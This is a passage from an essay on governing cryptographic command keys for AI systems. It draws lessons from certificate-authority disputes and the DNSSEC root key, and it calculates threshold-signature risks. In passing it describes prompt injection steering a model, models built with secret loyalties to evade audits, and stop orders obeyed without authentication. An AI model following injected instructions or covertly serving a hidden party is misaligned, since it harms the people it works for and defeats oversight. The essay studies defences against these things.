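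How much this matters depends on what a QWAC does. In its 2022 talk, Mozilla proposed keeping QWACs separate from the certificates that secure connections. The European technical standard that Bitkom cited allows this by letting a website use an ordinary certificate from a CA in the browser's root store for encryption and a second certificate to identify the site's owner. Bitkom wanted the rules to make explicit that providers of the second certificate need not belong to a root program.

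Under that design, a dishonest state-approved provider could give a false name for a site's owner, but it could not use the QWAC alone to read the site's traffic. Browser makers would still decide whom to trust with the encryption. If a QWAC also secures the connection, a browser maker that suspects the QWAC's issuer on evidence like that against DarkMatter could come into conflict with Article 45a.

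## What the record implies for custodians of keys that command AI systems

Mozilla and Google could stop trusting a CA they had previously accepted, but the designers of a powerful AI system may be unable to undo the mistake if they give its command key to the wrong people. A command key is a cryptographic key whose signature an AI system, or the machinery around it, accepts as proof that an order is authorised. A custodian is a person or body that holds such a key or a share of one.

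### How a command key would work

Suppose that a tax authority's AI system can look for fraud on its own but needs a signed order to freeze a bank account. A freeze might go like this:

1. A custodian writes an order that names the account, the action and an expiry time, then signs it with the secret half of the command key.
2. The AI system reads the order and sends the bank a request to freeze the account.
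3. An ordinary program with no AI in it holds the request on the way. It uses the public half of the key to check the signature, and makes sure that the order hasn't expired and that nobody has used it before.
4. If the request matches the order, the program lets it through. Otherwise the account stays open.

The separate program is there because a language model enforces its own permissions poorly. An attacker can hide an instruction in a document that the model reads, and the model may follow it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) concludes that limits written in ordinary language are not reliable enough on their own, and recommends fixed rules about which data and tools an AI system can reach.

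*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system similar to the tax example. Staff sign a sequence of instructions in advance, and each instruction contains a fingerprint of the next, so nobody can alter or reorder them unnoticed. A checking program releases one instruction at a time and refuses any action that doesn't fit it. In tests, hidden instructions could still fool the model but almost never led to a successful attack, because the model could not act outside what staff had signed. The method suits work that people can plan in advance, and the researchers excluded agents that freely choose their own tools.

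A command key doesn't make a model loyal. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned of secret loyalties, where a model serves one person or group while appearing to work normally. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that researchers built with such loyalties to test whether audits would find them. A secretly loyal model could do harm through any action that doesn't require a signature.

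If a custodian has been captured, the model and the checking program may both work perfectly while they carry out a disloyal person's order, so testing the model would not reveal the problem.

### What exists in 2026

Software signing keys are the oldest counterpart to keys that command AI systems. Phones and computers check the maker's signature before they install an update, so whoever holds the maker's signing key can change what those devices do.

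AI agents, meaning AI systems that act for someone, already use credentials too. Many rely on OAuth, the standard behind requests to let one app read another's calendar. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as the main way to authorise agents that reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. In *Provable Authority* (2026), Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, whose company sells a competing product, list several credentials for agents that spend money, including signed mandates from Google and schemes from Visa and from OpenAI and Stripe.

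Services mostly use these credentials to determine what an agent may do for its user. South and colleagues proposed extending them with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, which the user signs, specifies what the agent may do and when that permission ends.

In 2026, basic questions remained open about how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. Booth and colleagues raised these questions in a draft for the US standards institute NIST. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme note for Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

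Other designs are at an early stage. Racioppi's *Mandato* (2026) described a signed "mandate" and a program that blocks whatever the mandate does not allow, but the system was still being built. *HDP* (2026) presents a protocol that records what a human authorised and leaves enforcement to other software. A key that authorises the most dangerous orders to a powerful AI system would go further than any of these designs.

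### What carries over from certificates

In both systems, a valid signature shows which key was used but not the signer's motives. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own design, in which people sign decisions for an AI agent. A key holder can sign a malicious decision and the signature will pass every check, but the holder can't later deny having signed it. Google had the same kind of proof when it traced false certificates to CNNIC's root.

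A clean record is weak evidence that a CA is trustworthy, and it would be weaker still for many custodians. CAs sign certificates every day, which gives outsiders something to inspect, but custodians of an emergency key might sign nothing for years.

An AI system with a single operator might have nobody outside the company who can reject its command key. On the web, root programs decide which CAs users' software trusts, so Mozilla could drop TrustCor without TrustCor's consent. A company that builds an AI system might hold the command key, write the program that checks signatures and own the computers that run the system. Google comes close to this position on the web because it runs a CA and makes Chrome, but Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft can still reject Google's certificates in their own products.

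CNNIC's customers could buy certificates from other authorities, so excluding CNNIC was tolerable. But if an AI system accepts orders from only one key, rejecting that key's custodian leaves the system without lawful orders until someone installs a new key.

The harm would also differ in scale. Blocking a false certificate at least ends the interception, but an AI system that controls money or infrastructure could do its damage within seconds of a single order, before anyone could revoke the key.

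Command keys have two advantages over certificates. First, they are easier to limit. A CA's customers want certificates for all kinds of domains, but a custodian has no customers, so a designer can restrict the key to a short list of actions. Second, an AI system can require several signatures on each order. Rob Johnson's similar idea for certificates would have required every website to make changes, but the designer of one AI system can build in this requirement.

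### Whether affiliation should count for more

These differences are a reason to give more weight to who owns, employs or pays a custodian than Mozilla did with CNNIC. Evidence of misconduct might come only after an irreversible order, and there may be no equivalent of the browser that reported the false certificates in Cairo.

Wrongly rejecting a candidate for custodian would also do less harm than wrongly removing a CA, because the candidate loses an appointment that another qualified person can take. The designers only have to decide whether someone else would be a safer choice, not whether the candidate is probably disloyal.

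Vetting custodians can't replace technical limits on what each one can do, because a vetted custodian could still have hidden owners or be compelled by a court order, as a certificate authority could.

A more serious objection is that a test of loyalty gives power to whoever runs it. A leader who wanted to misuse an AI system could reject independent candidates as security risks, appoint obedient ones, and cite an official procedure as justification. Mozilla's cases show how much discretion the tester can have. Mozilla can refuse a CA without explanation, and DigitalTrust's appeal never reached anyone outside Mozilla. Other root programs were free to disagree with Mozilla about DarkMatter, but with a single command key, a biased choice of custodian would have no such check.

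The objection applies much more to a test of allegiance than to a ban on specific ties. Outsiders can check whether someone has worked for a spyware company in the past five years. A test of loyalty usually means loyalty to someone, and whoever runs the test is likely to have someone in mind. A list of banned ties can also exclude people close to the appointing body. If the head of an agency wants to command the AI system, working for that agency, as staff or as a contractor, should count against a candidate.

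A dishonest appointing body could still write the list to suit itself, for example by barring candidates with foreign relatives to exclude most members of a minority. Settling the list before anyone applies, publishing the reasons for each rejection, and letting a different body hear appeals would help. The list would also have to apply to everyone, or rejected candidates could complain of uneven treatment, as DigitalTrust did.

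It therefore seems right to disqualify a candidate for a specific tie, even without proof of misconduct, but wrong to treat general loyalty as a qualification.

### Rules for choosing custodians

The certificate disputes suggest more definite rules. A corporate custodian should name the people who ultimately own it. TrustCor gave conflicting accounts of its ownership, and outsiders had no register that could settle the matter. Mozilla's definition of control would be too loose for this purpose because it can overlook large minority owners. An individual custodian should name their employer and anyone else who pays them. Dishonest custodians will lie, but as with BJCA's declaration to Mozilla, a lie exposed later is a clear reason for removal.

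No custodian should share an owner or controller with a surveillance business. The rule has to cover common control because DarkMatter responded to criticism by moving its certificate business to a separate company with the same ultimate owner. For command keys, the ban might have to be wider. If an AI system chooses targets for an army, a company that sells that army missiles has a financial interest in what the system is ordered to do, even if the company does no surveillance.

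Custodians should also have a continuing duty to answer questions. Mozilla's deadline for TrustCor is a good model, and a custodian who missed one could lose the ability to sign until they answered. The body asking the questions would need limits on how many it could send, because otherwise it could disable any custodian by sending more than they could answer.

Technical controls should limit what the key can do, since CNNIC's contract alone did not restrain MCS. Racioppi's mandates show how such limits might work for an AI agent. Each mandate lists the tools the agent may use and the values allowed for each tool, such as a maximum payment, and can cap the total over a period. It also specifies whether the agent can take an action automatically, must wait for a person to confirm it, or may not take it at all. Someone who hijacks the agent can do no more than the mandate allows.

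*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) goes further and argues that people should trust an action because it comes with a checkable proof that it is correct, regardless of its origin. The agent would have to attach a mathematical proof that the action satisfies a formal rule, so even a captured custodian could not make the agent break the rule. This would reduce the need to judge custodians, but someone still has to write the rule and would become a custodian of sorts. A rule can also permit a bad order. The tax authority's program could verify that a freeze stays below a certain amount and has a case number, without detecting that the account belongs to the custodian's political opponent. Racioppi concedes that mandates have the same weakness, since they limit an agent's authority but can't supply judgement.

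Custodians should not be able to hand their signing power to anyone else, so that the authority to issue new orders stays with people who have been vetted. MCS and DarkMatter both got their signing power from an existing holder, without Mozilla having examined them. AI systems can still safely pass tasks to one another if the authority they pass on can't grow along the way. In Racioppi's design, an agent can issue a further mandate only if the new mandate is no broader than the original, and an action that needs a person's confirmation still needs it further down the chain. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) applies the same idea to signed instructions, which can gain restrictions as one agent passes them to another but can't lose any.

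Every order should go into a public log before the AI system acts on it. The program that checks a command key could require a receipt from the log, as browsers do for certificates. For orders that must stay secret for a time, custodians could publish a cryptographic fingerprint at once and the text later, so anyone could confirm that the text had not changed.

Someone needs to be responsible for reading the log, or a bad order could go unnoticed for as long as Fina's certificates did. If the system acts as soon as an order appears in the log, the log only helps investigators afterwards. A delay between publication and action would give people time to object, at least for orders that can wait.

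Someone other than the custodian must be able to remove the custodian. CNNIC and TrustCor both protested when browser makers stopped trusting them, but neither could prevent it. For an AI system, removal means changing the list of keys that the checking program accepts. Anyone who can change that list freely can also add their own key, which would give them more power than any custodian. One way to prevent this is to let one body delete a custodian's key but not add one, and have a different body appoint the replacement.

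### The internet's root key

Shared control already protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of servers. Someone who forges a DNS answer can send a visitor to the wrong server. To prevent this, an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers, and the chain of signatures leads up to a single root key. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, carry the public half of this key. The root key resembles a command key in that users have no competing root key to turn to.

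The secret half of the root key is stored in tamper-resistant hardware. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outsiders, called Crypto Officers, to activate it. They must come from "organizationally separate parties" and have no affiliation with the three organisations that run the root of the DNS: ICANN, which coordinates the system; its affiliate PTI, which manages the root key; and Verisign, which maintains the root's records.

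The officers and staff meet for a ceremony where they use the root key to sign the keys that Verisign uses day to day. Those keys change every three months, and CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) says the ceremonies are also quarterly.

The officers hold credentials that switch on the hardware, not pieces of the root key, and other people control access to the safe and the equipment, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC Key Rollover and the Governance of Irreversible Mistakes*. Three officers would therefore have to cooperate with staff to misuse the key. BTW Media considers the ceremony valuable because it turns a hidden administrative power into a series of steps that people can challenge.

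The selection rules come close to banning specific ties. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* asks for unpaid volunteers who know the internet's technical standards, its users or related fields, and excludes anyone from an organisation affiliated with the root's management. It therefore excludes people whom a test of loyalty to the operator would favour. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* publishes the officers' names and countries, which include Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic and the United States. The representatives are supposed to tell the internet community whether IANA is looking after the key properly, according to IANA's *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives*.

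IANA, which PTI runs, evaluates the candidates itself, which is a weakness because the organisation under supervision chooses its supervisors. It also pays for the volunteers' travel and gives them a stipend for incidental costs. These financial ties are modest, and volunteers could hardly attend without the money. A command key with higher stakes would need a more independent body to appoint its supervisors.

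### The 2026 key change

In October 2026, the DNS moved to a new root key for only the second time. ICANN says an upgrade to new hardware made a new key necessary. The change took years:

- In 2024, IANA's staff and the officers generated the new key.
- On 11 January 2025, it appeared in the DNS, where resolvers could begin to recognise it. Under the automatic procedure, a resolver has to observe a new key for 30 days before trusting it.
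- By July 2026, more than 95 percent of the resolvers that reported their status had accepted it.
- On 11 October 2026, at 14:00 UTC, it began signing in place of the old key. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says ICANN reported four days later that the change had gone as planned, although it was assessing reports that some systems had been affected.
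- On 11 January 2027, IANA is due to revoke the old key, exactly two years after the new one appeared.

ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) reports that ICANN postponed the first change from October 2017 to October 2018 because of confusing signals from the root servers.

A two-year timetable for changing the DNS root key makes sense because a mistake could break name lookups for many people, but it would be too slow to help against a captured custodian. The DNS can replace the people who activate the key without changing the key itself. Pia Gruvö became an officer in 2022 and George Michaelson in 2024, while the old root key stayed in use ahead of the October 2026 switch. An AI system's designers could copy this separation, so that they can replace a custodian in a day without changing the key that the system recognises.

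Under the automatic procedure, resolvers accept the new root key because the old one has signed it. If a command key worked the same way, a captured custodian could appoint a successor and keep control after being removed. The 30-day wait gives people time to notice a suspicious new key, but this helps only if someone other than the custodian has the authority to reject it.

The ceremony suits rare and predictable signatures. Three people can fly in every few months to sign keys, but not each time an AI system requests permission to freeze an account. They could sign everything remotely, but South and colleagues point out that people who receive too many permission requests start to approve them without reading. A custodian who does this gives little more protection than a captured one. It would be better to reserve shared control for the few orders that could do serious harm, and to cover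 routine work with narrow permissions that the custodians approve in advance.

The custodians also need to see what they are signing. Blackburn and colleagues describe payments in which two people approve the details shown on a screen, but the file sent to the bank contains different ones. Three honest custodians could authorise a disastrous command if they all relied on the same falsified display.

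### Three signatures out of five

Suppose that an AI system has five custodians and accepts an order if any three of them sign it. Each custodian has an invented 5 percent chance of being captured. If the captures are independent, the chance that three or more custodians are captured is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

or about 0.12 percent. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five custodians are captured, and the 10 is the number of ways to pick three people out of five. A system with only one custodian would have a 5 percent chance of obeying a captured one, so sharing control cuts the risk to roughly a fortieth.

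If three of the five custodians instead have the same hidden owner and obey its orders, and that owner has a 5 percent chance of capture, the risk rises to 5 percent, the same as with a single custodian. An attacker who captures the owner gets three signatures, and the other two custodians are too few to sign anything on their own. If only two of the five share an owner, the risk is about 0.7 percent, still six times the figure for independent custodians.

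A designer would have to compare every pair of custodians for connections, much as Reardon compared the officers of TrustCor and Measurement Systems. Checking each custodian separately would not reveal the difference between the two cases, because each has the same 5 percent chance of capture in both.

Several custodians could fail together even without a common owner. They might live under one government, which could compel all of them with a single court order, much as Soghoian and Stamm feared for CAs. They might depend on the same foundation for their salaries. They might use the same signing software and share its faults, as DarkMatter and other CAs apparently did.

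Software can enforce only part of this independence. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* describes a version of its design in which an order needs signatures from a set number of different registered people. This stops one custodian from signing three times, but it can't detect that three registered people answer to the same employer. Even the technical part is easy to get wrong. In the first version of *HDP*, one issuer's key makes all the signatures, so a signature shows only that the issuer recorded a step, and a record that names five people might be signed with a single key.

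### Custodians who refuse

Shared control also creates the opposite risk, that lawful orders are not carried out. Custodians might block them because they have taken bribes or disagree with a policy, or be unable to act because they are ill. Even willing custodians can be hard to assemble, as during the COVID-19 pandemic, when ICANN had to hold its ceremonies with remote attendance only.

If an order needs three of five signatures, three custodians can block it by refusing to sign. In the table, each custodian is assumed to act independently, with a 5 percent chance of signing a false order and a 5 percent chance of refusing a lawful one.

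| Signatures needed, out of five | Chance that captured custodians can issue a false order | Chance that refusals block a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 percent | 0.00003 percent |
| 2 | 2.3 percent | 0.003 percent |
| 3 | 0.12 percent | 0.12 percent |
| 4 | 0.003 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 5 | 0.00003 percent | 23 percent |

Requiring more signatures makes false orders harder to issue but legitimate orders easier to block, and it doesn't remove hidden connections between custodians. If three of the five custodians have the same owner and the system requires four signatures, the chance of a false order drops from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. But the chance of a legitimate order being blocked is about 5.2 percent, because the owner can now block any order by having two of its three custodians refuse to sign.

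Different orders can have different thresholds. Requiring four signatures is usually safer for an order to launch something irreversible, even at the risk of a refusal. Two might be enough for an order to stop the AI system. By the table's figures, there would then be a 2.3 percent chance that captured custodians could wrongly stop the system, but they could almost never prevent a justified stop.

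An order to stop an AI system still needs a signature. *The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that an AI agent may obey a command to stop without checking who sent it or whether the sender was authorized. A criminal could use this to shut down an AI system guarding a network. Stopping can also do harm, for instance when the system is halfway through moving patients' records.

The hardest question is what to do about a custodian who keeps refusing to sign. Custodians offer no protection against a head of government who can dismiss anyone who refuses, but if nobody can dismiss them, five unelected people can overrule a lawful government indefinitely. Requiring a written reason for each refusal would help, as would letting a court decide whether the order was lawful. The rules could also make a dismissed custodian's replacement wait some months before signing the order their predecessor refused. A government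 with a good reason for the order could usually persuade three of the existing custodians in the meantime, while one that wanted to install loyalists would have to do it slowly and in public.
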